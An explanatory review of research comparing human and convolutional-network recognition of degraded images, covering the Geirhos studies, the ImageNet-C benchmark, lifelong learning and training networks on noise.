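# Human and convolutional-network robustness to image degradations, and lifelong learning as a remedy

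## Image degradations, recognition networks and lifelong learning

Image degradations, such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast, weaken or disturb the visible signal in an image without changing its correct label. For example, the correct label for a blurred photograph of a dog is still "dog". People cope well with most degradations, including some they have never seen before. The neural networks of the 2010s had caught up with people on clean photographs, but they often failed on degraded ones. They lacked robustness, which is the ability to maintain recognition accuracy as a degradation gets stronger.

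Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a ResNet-50 network to sort photographs into sixteen everyday categories (dog, car, chair and so on). The training photographs had salt-and-pepper noise, which turns each pixel pure black or pure white with a set probability. They then tested the network on photographs with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within a set range. Accuracy was close to chance (6.25% for sixteen categories). Training on uniform noise and testing on salt-and-pepper noise failed in the same way. Neither noise is too hard for such a network in itself, since networks trained and tested on the same noise classified more than 70% of photographs correctly.

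The result is striking because uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise look much alike to people, but this similarity is less well supported than the rest of the claim. Geirhos and colleagues compared the two noises only informally, and they measured human accuracy on uniform noise but not on salt-and-pepper noise. A formal test would be unlikely to overturn this similarity.

The suggested remedy was lifelong learning, in which a system learns a series of tasks, remembers how to do the earlier ones and uses what it learned from them in the later ones. Whether this could work depends on what a recognition network computes and what counts as a difference between training and testing.

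### What the networks compute

A digital colour image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional network applies the same small learned filters across the whole image, layer after layer. A filter is a little block of weights, often three pixels by three. At each position $(i,j)$ the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products:

$$z_{i,j} = b + \sum_{u,v,c} w_{u,v,c}\; x_{i+u,\,j+v,\,c}$$

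Here $x$ is the image, $c$ runs over the three colour channels, $w$ holds the filter's weights and $b$ is a constant. The network usually sets negative results to zero. The results form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. For instance, a filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives large values along certain vertical edges. The second layer applies its own filters to the first layer's maps, and so on. Because the maps shrink with depth, deeper filters cover larger parts of the image. The last layer turns the final maps into one score per category, and the category with the highest score is the network's answer.

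Noise enters this calculation at the first step. Adding noise $n$ to an image $x$ adds an extra term to each sum, the filter's weights times the noise. Training on clean photographs does not directly adjust the weights to cancel that term.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them automatically. The training procedure runs a small batch of labelled photographs through the network, computes a loss that is large when the network gives the correct category a low probability, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The photographs usually come from ImageNet, whose standard 2012 version has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds. AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and the ResNet family, the convolutional networks that appear most often in this literature, were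 all trained on it.

A vision transformer, a design that came into wide use after 2020, starts differently. It cuts the image into patches, commonly sixteen pixels square, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then computes how much each patch should draw on each of the others:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

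The vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ are learned transformations of the patches, and $d$ is the length of $q$ and $k$. The weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the image and can link its opposite corners in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter has the same weights for every image and covers only a small neighbourhood. Both designs can be trained in the same way, so a vision transformer also depends on its training images.

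### Training and test distributions

Suppose photographs $x$ and their labels $y$ come from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Researchers usually test a classifier $f$ on new examples from $\mathcal{D}$, and the fraction it labels correctly estimates $P(f(x)=y)$. This assumes that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution. Applying a degradation $c$ to the test images breaks this assumption if the training set contained no images of that kind. The test then estimates $P(f(c(x))=y)$ and is called out-of-distribution.

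Whether an image is out-of-distribution for a network depends on the network's training set. A photograph full of uniform noise is out-of-distribution for a network trained on clean images, but not for a specialist network, meaning one trained on the degradation it is then tested on. A specialist's high score is therefore an i.i.d. result, however bad the images look, and is not evidence of general robustness.

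The comparison is harder to make with people, because nobody can list the images a person has learned from. Geirhos and colleagues grant that people experience rain, snow and changing light over a lifetime, but argue that this cannot fully explain human robustness. For example, someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival parade. They want self-driving cars to have the same ability, since manufacturers cannot know in advance everything that will blow across the road. Observers are also unlikely to have seen most of the study's laboratory manipulations in that exact form. The argument is reasonable, but it does not establish how much experience with roughly similar degradations helps.

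### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard set of degraded images for comparing networks on this kind of test. They applied fifteen types of degradation ("corruptions", in their wording) at five severities each to ImageNet's validation photographs, which networks do not train on, producing 75 degraded versions of the set. They also made four extra types so that researchers could tune their methods without using the fifteen test types.

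| Family | Types in the test | Extra type for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Most of these degradations imitate ones that occur in real cameras. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, can come from bit errors. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the degradation from image to image. For example, each photograph in the fog set has its own fog cloud. They saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even those in the Gaussian-noise set are also slightly degraded by compression.

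The score needs some care, because fog hides objects more than a change of brightness does and a plain average of errors would mix hard types with easy ones. For each type $c$, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a network's error rates $E$ over the five severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the 2012 network that they use as a baseline:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

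The mean corruption error is the average over the fifteen corruption types. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. A second measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error on clean images, so it measures only how much the network's error rises when the images are degraded.

The two measures can rank networks differently. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, far better than AlexNet's 100%, but its relative error was 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. It made fewer mistakes on degraded images mainly because it was more accurate overall (23.9% error on clean images, against 43.5% for AlexNet), and degradation raised its error rate no less than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks. A claim that a newer network is "more robust" is therefore hard to interpret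 without knowing which measure it uses.

Both measures are averages over a fixed list of degradations, unlike adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under the worst small change an attacker could craft for a particular network.

In the first version of their work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) ruled out training on any of ImageNet-C's 75 degraded versions. Their 2019 paper discourages it and asks researchers to say so if they do it. Without some such rule, a network could score well by learning each of the fifteen degradation types separately. Researchers may train on other degradations, including uniform noise, which the 2019 paper names. Training a network on uniform noise and then testing it on ImageNet-C's impulse noise is close to the salt-and-pepper test that ResNet-50 failed.

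*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C includes three noises and four blurs but no occlusions, shifts or rotations. Geirhos and colleagues did test rotation, so their tests only partly overlap with the benchmark. Because ImageNet-C scores are measured relative to AlexNet, they rank networks against one another but do not directly measure how far those networks are from human vision.

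### Lifelong learning

Lifelong learning, the idea that Geirhos and colleagues turned to, is much older than ResNet. Thrun (1996), in *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?*, described a learner that faces a stream of tasks over its lifetime. When it reaches the $n$-th task, it can use what it learned from the previous $n-1$ to learn more from the new training examples.

He tried this on object recognition. The new task was to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after training on a single picture of each. Conventional methods, using only those two pictures, classified about 60% of the test images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Other methods also used a hundred pictures of each of five unrelated objects: a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a Coke can and a book. One of them used these to train a network to detect whether any two pictures show the same object,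 then used that network to recognise the shoe, and reached 75%. Two further methods did about as well, while a fourth gained almost nothing. With twenty training pictures the advantage had mostly gone, as a conventional neural network got 88.4% and the best method with access to the other objects got 90.8%.

The five objects helped because recognising any object means ignoring the same changes, such as those in rotation, position, size and lighting. A system can learn to ignore them from a hammer as well as from a shoe. Thrun stated that this depends on the tasks being "appropriately related", a condition that is hard to meet for image degradations. Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise look similar to people, but training ResNet-50 on one did not improve its performance on the other.

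Chen and Liu (2016) define lifelong learning more fully in *Lifelong Machine Learning*, the textbook that Geirhos and colleagues cite. The learner has worked through tasks $T_1, \dots, T_N$, each with its own dataset, and has stored what it learned in a knowledge base. It uses the knowledge base to help with task $T_{N+1}$, then adds what it learned from that task. Chen and Liu list three defining characteristics: learning continues, knowledge accumulates, and old knowledge helps new learning. The second edition (2018) adds two more, the ability to discover new tasks and the ability to keep learning while in use. Chen and Liu also warn that old knowledge can make results worse if it is incorrect or doesn't apply to the new task.

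Geirhos and colleagues applied this to vision by treating each degradation as a task. The sixteen categories stay the same and only the degradation changes. They asked how well a system copes with a new degradation after learning to cope with certain others. They argued that training on every degradation could not solve the problem, because there is no limit to the possible degradations. They also offered their 82,880 human trials as a reference for how robust such a system should become.

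Their version of the problem is harder than Thrun's. His learner saw at least one example of the new task, while theirs has to handle a new degradation without any training on it. They recommended a lifelong approach but did not test one. When they trained a network on several degradations, they mixed the degradations from the start instead of introducing them one after another. The 2018 paper's proposal is best read as a way to frame the problem and a dataset for measuring progress, not as a method they had shown to work.

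It also combines three demands that need separate tests. Suppose a network trains on several degradations, one after another. Let $A_{k,j}$ be its accuracy on degradation $j$ after training on the first $k$, with $A_{0,j}$ its accuracy before training on any of them.

Keeping old skills means that $A_{k,j}$ stays close to $A_{j,j}$ for every earlier degradation $j<k$. A sharp drop is called catastrophic forgetting. Learning new skills means that $A_{k,k}$ comes close to a specialist network's accuracy on the same degradation. Forward transfer is improvement on degradations not yet trained, which requires $A_{k,j}$ to exceed $A_{0,j}$ for some $j>k$. A fair test of forward transfer needs a comparison network trained for the same time, because longer training can raise accuracy by itself.

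A system can meet some of these demands and miss the others. An engineer could store a separate specialist for each degradation and switch between them by hand. That system would forget nothing and learn each new degradation as well as any specialist, but it might still fail on a degradation it had not been trained on. A network whose weights stay fixed after the first degradation also forgets nothing, but it cannot learn later degradations. ResNet-50's failure on uniform noise was a failure of forward transfer alone, because it had learned salt-and-pepper noise well and had no later training that could have made it forget.

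So preventing forgetting would not by itself answer the question that Geirhos and colleagues asked. Yet, as Chen and Liu noted in their second edition, most lifelong-learning research on deep networks at the time was about forgetting, and little of it was about using what a network already knows to learn the next task better.

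## People and networks tested on the same degraded images

People struggle to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, get tired, and can study a photograph for as long as the experimenter allows, while a convolutional network never tires and answers after one pass through the image. Geirhos and colleagues designed their 2018 experiments to remove as many of these differences as they could.

### One trial

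The observer sits in a dark room, chin on a rest, 123 cm from a screen. A small square appears for 300 milliseconds to show where to look. A photograph about six centimetres wide then appears for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of random noise, the mask, for another 200. Sixteen icons then appear for 1,500 milliseconds, and the observer clicks on the best match: airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven or truck. Observers guess if they are unsure. If they click more than once, the last click counts. If they don't click at all, the trial counts as an error, which happened in about 1.9% of trials. One trial takes 2.2 seconds, and each observer did 1,120 or 1,280 of them per experiment, after about ten minutes of practice.

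The short display and the mask are meant to make the human task more like the network's. In the brain, later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, so a person could go on processing an image after it disappears. The networks in the study have no such feedback. The mask disrupts as much of the brain's feedback as this kind of experiment can, though probably not all of it. The display also lasts only 200 milliseconds, about the length of a single glance, so observers cannot inspect a photograph part by part.

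No observer saw the same photograph twice within an experiment, so memory could not help. Mild and severe degradations came in random order.

### From 1,000 outputs to sixteen answers

A network trained on ImageNet gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. Geirhos and colleagues grouped these using WordNet, a database that records, for instance, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. If $S_k$ is the set of ImageNet categories that belong to everyday category $k$, and $p_j$ is the network's probability for ImageNet category $j$, the score for $k$ is

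$$P_k = \sum_{j \in S_k} p_j$$

The everyday category with the highest score is the network's answer. Outputs that belong to none of the sixteen do not count.

Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.12 to German shepherd, 0.10 to golden retriever, 0.08 to border collie and 0.20 to tabby cat. The dog breeds add up to 0.30, so the answer is "dog". An earlier version of the work, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), instead used the single most probable ImageNet category that belongs to one of the sixteen, which would make the answer "cat" in this example.

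Summing seems the better rule for a network that recognises a dog but not the breed, but it favours everyday categories with many members. A network that gave all 1,000 categories the same probability would answer "dog" because ImageNet contains so many breeds.

### The twelve manipulations

Each of the twelve experiments used one way of changing the photographs, usually at several strengths.

| Manipulation | What it does to the photograph | Settings | Observers |
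|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | removes the colour | 2 | 3 |
| Opponent colours | replaces each colour with its opposite, at the same brightness | 2 | 6 |
| Contrast | squeezes all pixel values towards mid-grey | 8 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | shifts every pixel by a random amount | 8 | 5 |
| Low-pass filtering | blurs it, removing fine detail | 8 | 6 |
| High-pass filtering | removes coarse light and dark areas, leaving fine detail | 8 | 6 |
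| Phase noise | randomly shifts the wave patterns that make up the image | 7 | 6 |
| Power equalisation | gives those wave patterns the average strengths of all the test images | 2 | 6 |
| Rotation | turns it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 4 | 6 |
| Eidolon I, II and III | scrambles its structure, with different balances of local and global disorder | 8 each | 5 |

The settings include the unchanged or least changed version. Apart from the two colour experiments, all the tests used greyscale photographs.

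The contrast and noise manipulations are simple enough to work through by hand. Let $x$ be a pixel's value, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let $c$ be the contrast level, from 1 (unchanged) down to 0.01. The new value is

$$x' = c\,x + \frac{1-c}{2}$$

For uniform noise, Geirhos and colleagues first reduced the contrast to 30% and then added a random number $n$, drawn separately for each pixel:

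$$x'' = x' + n, \qquad n \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-w,\, w)$$

The width $w$ ran from 0 to 0.9. If a result fell below 0 or above 1, they set it to 0 or 1.

At 30% contrast, a bright pixel with value 0.8 becomes $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.35 = 0.59$. Noise of width 0.35 then moves it to a random value between 0.24 and 0.94. A dark pixel with value 0.2 becomes 0.41 at the same contrast, and the noise moves it to a value between 0.06 and 0.76. The two pixels started 0.6 apart, but their possible values now overlap from 0.24 to 0.76, which is about three quarters of each range. A single pixel therefore carries little information about whether the original was bright or dark, and an observer has to combine many neighbouring pixels to find the object.

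Reducing the contrast keeps all pixels between 0.35 and 0.65 before noise is added, so noise with a width of 0.35 never pushes a pixel out of range. At a width of 0.9, the researchers had to clip 44.4% of pixels to black or white. Clipping changes the character of the noise but not the conclusions, because the networks in the 2017 version already performed at chance at a width of 0.35.

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. Each wave has an amplitude, the strength of its stripes, and a phase, their position. Phase noise shifts each phase by a random angle between $-w$ and $w$ without changing the amplitudes. Edges begin to break apart because they depend on many waves lining up. When $w$ is 180 degrees, the phases are completely random. Power equalisation keeps the phases but replaces each image's amplitudes with the average over all the test images.

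The eidolon images come from a software toolbox by Koenderink and colleagues that scrambles an image's structure. The reach parameter sets how strong the distortion is, and the coherence parameter sets how much small parts of the image stay intact while the overall arrangement is disrupted. The three eidolon experiments used coherence values of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.

### The scores

Geirhos and colleagues used the 82,880 human trials to compare people with GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, three networks trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and opponent-colour images. People did slightly better on low contrast, phase noise and power equalisation, and led by a larger margin on uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering, rotation and all three eidolon tests.

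The rotation result differs a little from the others. Turning a photograph upside down hides nothing, so the networks' difficulty with rotated images cannot come from a weak signal.

The 2017 version gives exact figures for uniform noise, but it tests the older AlexNet and the slightly smaller VGG-16 instead of ResNet-152 and VGG-19. The last column shows the noise width at which each fell to about 46% accuracy.

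| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at width 0.1 | Width at about 46% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 |

All these images were greyscale and at 30% contrast, even those without noise. VGG-16 was more accurate than people on the noise-free images, so its failure when noise was added was not a general weakness at recognising objects. Noise of width 0.1 lowered people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and each network's by more than 45. The last column shows that people tolerated noise three and a half to six times as wide as the networks did.

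On eidolon images with full coherence, the gap was widest at a reach of 8, where people averaged 75.3% accuracy and the three networks 38.3%. The gap closed at both ends of the scale, because people and networks both did well on very mildly distorted images and performed near chance on very strongly distorted ones.

The results for contrast were much less one-sided, and they show that even in 2017 people were not more robust than every network to every degradation. People, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored between 91% and 94% at full contrast. As contrast decreased, accuracy fell faster for AlexNet and GoogLeNet than for people, but not for VGG-16, which still got 17.5% right at 1% contrast, where people were at chance. Removing colour lowered accuracy by an average of 1.9 points for people and 4.8 for the networks, with AlexNet accounting for most of the difference.

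Other researchers have since reported the weakness to noise. In 2021 work by Jang and colleagues, convolutional networks recognised objects in Gaussian noise less well than people did. Jeon, Parde and Tong cite this work in *Investigating the impact of Gaussian noise on face recognition performance* (2024), and wanted to know whether the same was true of faces.

All of these scores describe networks designed between 2012 and 2015 and cannot be used as estimates for the much larger models that came later.

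### Networks that gave the same answer to almost everything

Accuracy does not show what kind of mistakes a network makes. Geirhos and colleagues also measured how evenly people and networks spread their answers over the sixteen categories, using the Shannon entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the fraction of all answers that went to category $i$. The test contained equally many images of each category. If all sixteen answers are equally frequent, each $p_i$ is 1/16 and the entropy is 4 bits, the maximum. If every answer is the same, it is 0. A high entropy does not mean high accuracy, since someone who guesses at random with no favourites also scores 4 bits.

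The entropy of people's answers stayed close to 4 bits as the images got worse, because people still spread their guesses fairly evenly when they could no longer recognise much. The networks increasingly gave the same few answers. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.3% of all images and GoogLeNet for 85.7%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. Even if AlexNet had spread its remaining answers evenly, the entropy would have been only about 0.7 bits.

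In the 2018 study, ResNet-152 also answered "bottle" for almost every image with strong noise, but it preferred "dog" and "bird" under phase noise. The large number of dog breeds in ImageNet may contribute to the "dog" answers, given how the study added up probabilities. Adding up probabilities cannot explain the preference for "bottle", because AlexNet and GoogLeNet also chose it under the 2017 rule, which did not add them up. The preferred answers also did not simply match how common the categories were in the training data.

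The networks' probabilities generally spread over more of the 1,000 categories as images got worse, which is sensible when the signal is disappearing. But under the strongest uniform noise and eidolon distortions, the probabilities of all three networks in the 2018 study became concentrated on fewer categories again. An engineer who relied on a network's confidence to detect unreadable images would have missed some of the worst ones.

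Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the collapse comes from always taking the highest-scoring answer, which turns a slight preference into a unanimous one. They flattened ResNet-50's probabilities by varying amounts, then drew its answers at random according to them. This spread the answers out. But at a noise width of 0.1, by the time the entropy of ResNet-50's answers matched that of people's, its accuracy had fallen below 10%, against 75% for people, because its probabilities lacked most of the information needed to answer well.

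The 2017 version also compared which categories people and networks mixed up. On clean colour photographs the patterns were similar. People shown a cat clicked "cat" 77.5% of the time and "dog" 11.7% of the time, and networks also tended to confuse related things, such as cars and trucks. To compare mistakes under noise, Geirhos and colleagues gave people stronger noise than the networks so that both had about the same accuracy. The patterns still became less alike as the task got harder. This comparison covered only whole categories, and later work used error consistency to measure whether people and networks fail on the same individual photographs.

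### Dodge and Karam's tests

Dodge and Karam (2017) ran such a comparison before Geirhos and his co-authors did, in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*. They recruited fifteen people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants had to tell apart ten breeds of dog in photographs with Gaussian noise or blur. They had unlimited time and could view sample photographs of each breed while deciding. On clean photographs they averaged 92.9%, after the researchers excluded one person who scored 8%.

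People did much better on degraded photographs than VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a version of Google's Inception network. They stayed ahead even after Dodge and Karam trained the networks further on images with the same type of degradation. Blur hurt people more than noise did, while the opposite was true of the networks. Without this extra training, the networks classified most of the badly degraded images as one or two breeds, much as AlexNet and GoogLeNet settled on "bottle".

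The procedure has a weakness that may have enlarged the gap. Participants first saw each photograph in its most degraded version, and saw a clearer version later if they got it wrong. Once they got it right, Dodge and Karam assumed they would also get every clearer version right. A person who guessed at random among the ten breeds would therefore have up to five chances with each photograph, and would get credit at the mildest level about 41% of the time ($1 - 0.9^5$). The networks went through the same steps, but a network that answers with the same breed at every level gets only one real chance. Repeated guessing probably matters most at the milder levels. At the strongest level everyone had made only one attempt, so it cannot explain a human lead there.

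To address the loosely controlled conditions of online testing, Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, ran a second experiment in a laboratory, where they showed eight people each image for only 100 milliseconds. They chose eight easy categories, including butterflies, dolphins and flamingos, and people got 99.3% of the clean images right. Under noise and blur, people again did far better than networks trained on clean images. Networks fine-tuned on degraded images came close to people at most levels of degradation, but people still did better at the strongest levels.

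Dodge and Karam concluded that human vision is better than the networks at using the overall impression from a 100-millisecond glance. The display was too short for eye movements, but it was followed by a cross on a plain screen rather than a noise mask, so people could keep processing the image after it disappeared. Dodge and Karam admit that simple colour cues may have been enough to tell such easy categories apart, which would have helped the networks. Dodge and Karam (2019) later published a journal article on the comparison, *Human and DNN Classification Performance on Images With Quality Distortions*.

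Depending on the experiment, people had unlimited viewing time with sample photographs at hand, saw each image for 100 milliseconds without a mask, or saw it for 200 milliseconds with one. In all of the experiments, people did better than networks under strong noise, at least when the networks had trained only on clean images. A quirk in any one design is unlikely to explain that result.

### Whether the comparison was fair

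Each experiment tested three to six observers. Experiments of this kind usually collect many trials from each of a few people, and here each observer completed 160 trials at every noise width. Five observers therefore give 800 trials per width, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points when accuracy is near 75%. At a noise width of 0.1, people led the best network by 31 points, a gap too large to be explained by chance variation between trials.

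The observers were students in their late teens and twenties, and one of them, an author of the study, took part in every experiment except the eidolon ones. The results are therefore weak evidence of how robustness varies in the wider population, and the small leads are less secure than the large ones. Later experimenters have recruited more people. The conference abstract *Better Models Through Worse Images* describes a test with twenty people per condition, in which images began extremely blurred or noisy and gradually became clearer until people could identify the category.

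Several features of the 2018 design put people at a disadvantage. The photographs came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already trained on clean, labelled copies of them and probably scored higher on undegraded images than they would have on new photographs. Observers saw each image for a fifth of a second and had a second and a half to click on the right icon. The random order of noise levels probably lowered their scores too, as Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2017, because people tend to do better when they see the same level many times in a row. With more time and new photographs, the human lead would probably have been larger.

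People, in turn, had a smaller advantage in the colour, contrast, uniform-noise and eidolon experiments, where they saw images of 256 by 256 pixels while the networks received only the central 224 by 224, about 77% of the area. Geirhos and colleagues corrected this for the other experiments. The crop can hardly explain the results under noise, since VGG-16 got nearly 90% right on noise-free images cropped the same way.

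File format affected the contrast results. Geirhos and colleagues first ran the contrast experiment in 2017 on JPEG files, which lose some information in compression. When they repeated it with PNG files, which avoid this loss, VGG-16's accuracy rose by 8.8 points on average, GoogLeNet's by 3.3 and AlexNet's by 1.6. Three of the original five observers repeated the test on PNG files about six months later and improved by 2.7 points. The file format alone had therefore made VGG-16 look about six points worse relative to people. The other 2017 experiments showed no such effect, but the human lead on contrast is small enough for file format to matter.

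Matthias Bethge, a senior author of the 2018 study, later helped to write *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020). It advises researchers to make the conditions for people and machines as similar as possible and to be explicit about any differences that remain. It also warns against attributing a difference in scores to one particular cause, since people and networks differ in many ways.

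In one example, Funke and colleagues showed that a reported gap between people and machines disappeared when the test images were chosen differently. In 2016 Ullman and colleagues cropped and shrunk photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small reduction lowered the proportion of people who recognised it by 0.71 on average. For computer-vision systems tested on the same crops, the drop was only 0.14, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that the machines lacked features that human recognition depends on. But they had chosen the crops by finding the point where people failed. When Funke and colleagues instead searched for the point where a network failed, the network's drop was 0.99.

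The 2018 study does not have this flaw. Geirhos and his co-authors degraded the images using the same formulas at the same strengths for people and networks, and did not select photographs that people happened to recognise.

Another of the five-point examples supports the kind of test they ran. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline. On new drawings of the same kind, it got 99.95% right and people got 88.4%. When the lines were white instead of black, people did just as well, but the network fell almost to chance. If the team had tested only drawings like those in the training set, ResNet-50 would have seemed better than people at detecting closed outlines.

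But people have seen white lines before, which is the hardest objection to answer. Dodge and Karam raised it against the 2017 version of the Geirhos study. Its networks had trained only on ordinary photographs, while people might have seen degraded images before, which would have given them an unfair advantage. Funke and colleagues also list lifelong experience among the differences between people and networks that researchers need to account for.

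The confetti example from the 2018 study is one reply, but Geirhos and colleagues had already given a more testable one in 2017. People recognised eidolon images far better than the networks did, though they are very unlikely to have had much exposure to them. This is the best evidence in the 2017 study that human robustness goes beyond familiar degradations, but it is weaker than it first appears because the eidolon toolbox aims to imitate how objects look in peripheral vision. If it succeeds, people have a lifetime of practice with something similar.

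How much this objection matters depends on the question. The comparison was fair for someone choosing between a person and an off-the-shelf network of 2015 to read noisy photographs, because the source of the person's ability did not affect that choice. But the comparison does not show that the human visual system would generalise better than a network with the same experience. Geirhos and colleagues left the cause open, naming network design, training data and training methods as possible explanations. Researchers cannot remove a person's past experience, but they can give a network more experience by training it on degraded images.

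## Training networks on degraded images

Geirhos and colleagues gave networks that extra experience in the second half of the 2018 study. They trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights on degraded photographs, then tested each network on the degradations it had trained on and on others.

The training photographs came from the sixteen everyday categories, which cover about a fifth of ImageNet, and the network had sixteen outputs instead of 1,000. Some categories have far more photographs than others, so the loss weighted each photograph in inverse proportion to the size of its category. Each time a photograph came up in training, the software degraded it afresh at a strength picked at random from the levels used in the tests.

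Training used nine kinds of image: colour, greyscale, low contrast, low-pass filtered (blurred), high-pass filtered, phase noise, rotated, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise. Eidolon images were left out because they took too long to generate in the numbers needed. Uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise were both applied to greyscale photographs at 30% contrast, and the salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels.

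### One degradation per network

The first nine networks, A1 to A9, were each trained on one kind of image for 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). A1, the baseline, trained on ordinary colour photographs. Each network trained on a degradation beat people by a large margin on that degradation, wherever human results were available. Dodge and Karam's fine-tuned networks had not done so at the strongest levels of degradation.

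The specialists also stopped giving the same few answers. Even at noise levels where they classified few photographs correctly, the entropy of their answers stayed close to the entropy of human answers.

The claim that specialists outperform people needs qualification. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) point out in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* that the specialists had trained on the photographs in the test, which probably raised their scores, as it did for the pretrained networks. People also had only about ten minutes of practice, while a specialist went through its whole training set a hundred times.

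Neither point helps explain how specialists performed on degradations they had not trained on. Compared with A1, training on one kind of image slightly improved accuracy on a few other kinds and lowered it on some. On each of the two noises, every network that had not trained on that noise performed close to chance, including the specialist in the other noise. This failure is even harder to explain if the test photographs were familiar.

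### Mixtures of degradations

A network might need to see more than one degradation before it learns anything general. The next set of networks, B1 to B9, therefore trained on equal parts uniform noise and a second kind of image. Geirhos and colleagues chose uniform noise because it was among the hardest degradations for every network. The B networks did better than the A networks on the degradations in their training sets and on a few others.

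However, the B networks trained for 200 epochs and the A networks for only 100, a confound that Geirhos and his co-authors point out. In their results, B9, which trained on uniform noise for 200 epochs, was more accurate on uniform noise than A9, which trained on it for 100. Longer training alone can therefore raise accuracy, and it may account for most of the B networks' advantage.

A B network trains on the second degradation for half of its 200 epochs, so it gets about as many examples of that degradation as the corresponding specialist does. The extra 100 epochs are all uniform noise. The researchers did not train a third network that used those epochs for something else, such as ordinary photographs, so they could not tell whether the noise itself helped.

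The last two networks, C1 and C2, each trained for 200 epochs on eight of the nine kinds of image. One was trained without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Both reached high accuracy on all eight kinds, nearly as high as the specialists', with only about 25 epochs' worth of training on each. A single ResNet-50 can therefore learn to handle many degradations.

After training on eight kinds of image, including the other noise, the network was only 11 to 14% accurate on the noise left out. Chance was 6.25% and a specialist reached 70% or more, so the training closed at most about an eighth of the gap between them.

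Geirhos and colleagues concluded that data augmentation with degraded images may not be enough to make networks robust. The evidence is strong for this pair of noises and this way of training, but much weaker for augmentation in general, because the clearest failures all involve the same two noises.

### Noise training that carried over

The main contrary evidence came from Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), whose senior authors again included Matthias Bethge. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, they found that training on a single type of noise helped with many other degradations.

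They started with a ResNet-50 that had already trained on ImageNet and continued its training. In each batch, half of the photographs stayed clean and half received Gaussian noise. For the noisy half, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2)} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

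Here $x$ is a photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1, $y$ is its label and $\delta$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, which sets its strength. Rusak and colleagues tried a range of values for $\sigma$ and got the best results at about 0.5, which is very strong noise.

They tested the networks on ImageNet-C. Gaussian noise is one of its fifteen corruption types, so they also trained a network on speckle noise, one of the extra types meant for tuning. The table gives accuracy for some of the types, averaged over the five severity levels.

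| ImageNet-C type | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained on speckle noise | Trained on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 55% | 58% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 49% | 57% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 43% | 47% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27% | 32% | 38% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 49% | 55% |
| Snow | 33% | 34% | 35% |
| Contrast | 39% | 41% | 39% |
| Fog | 46% | 46% | 44% |

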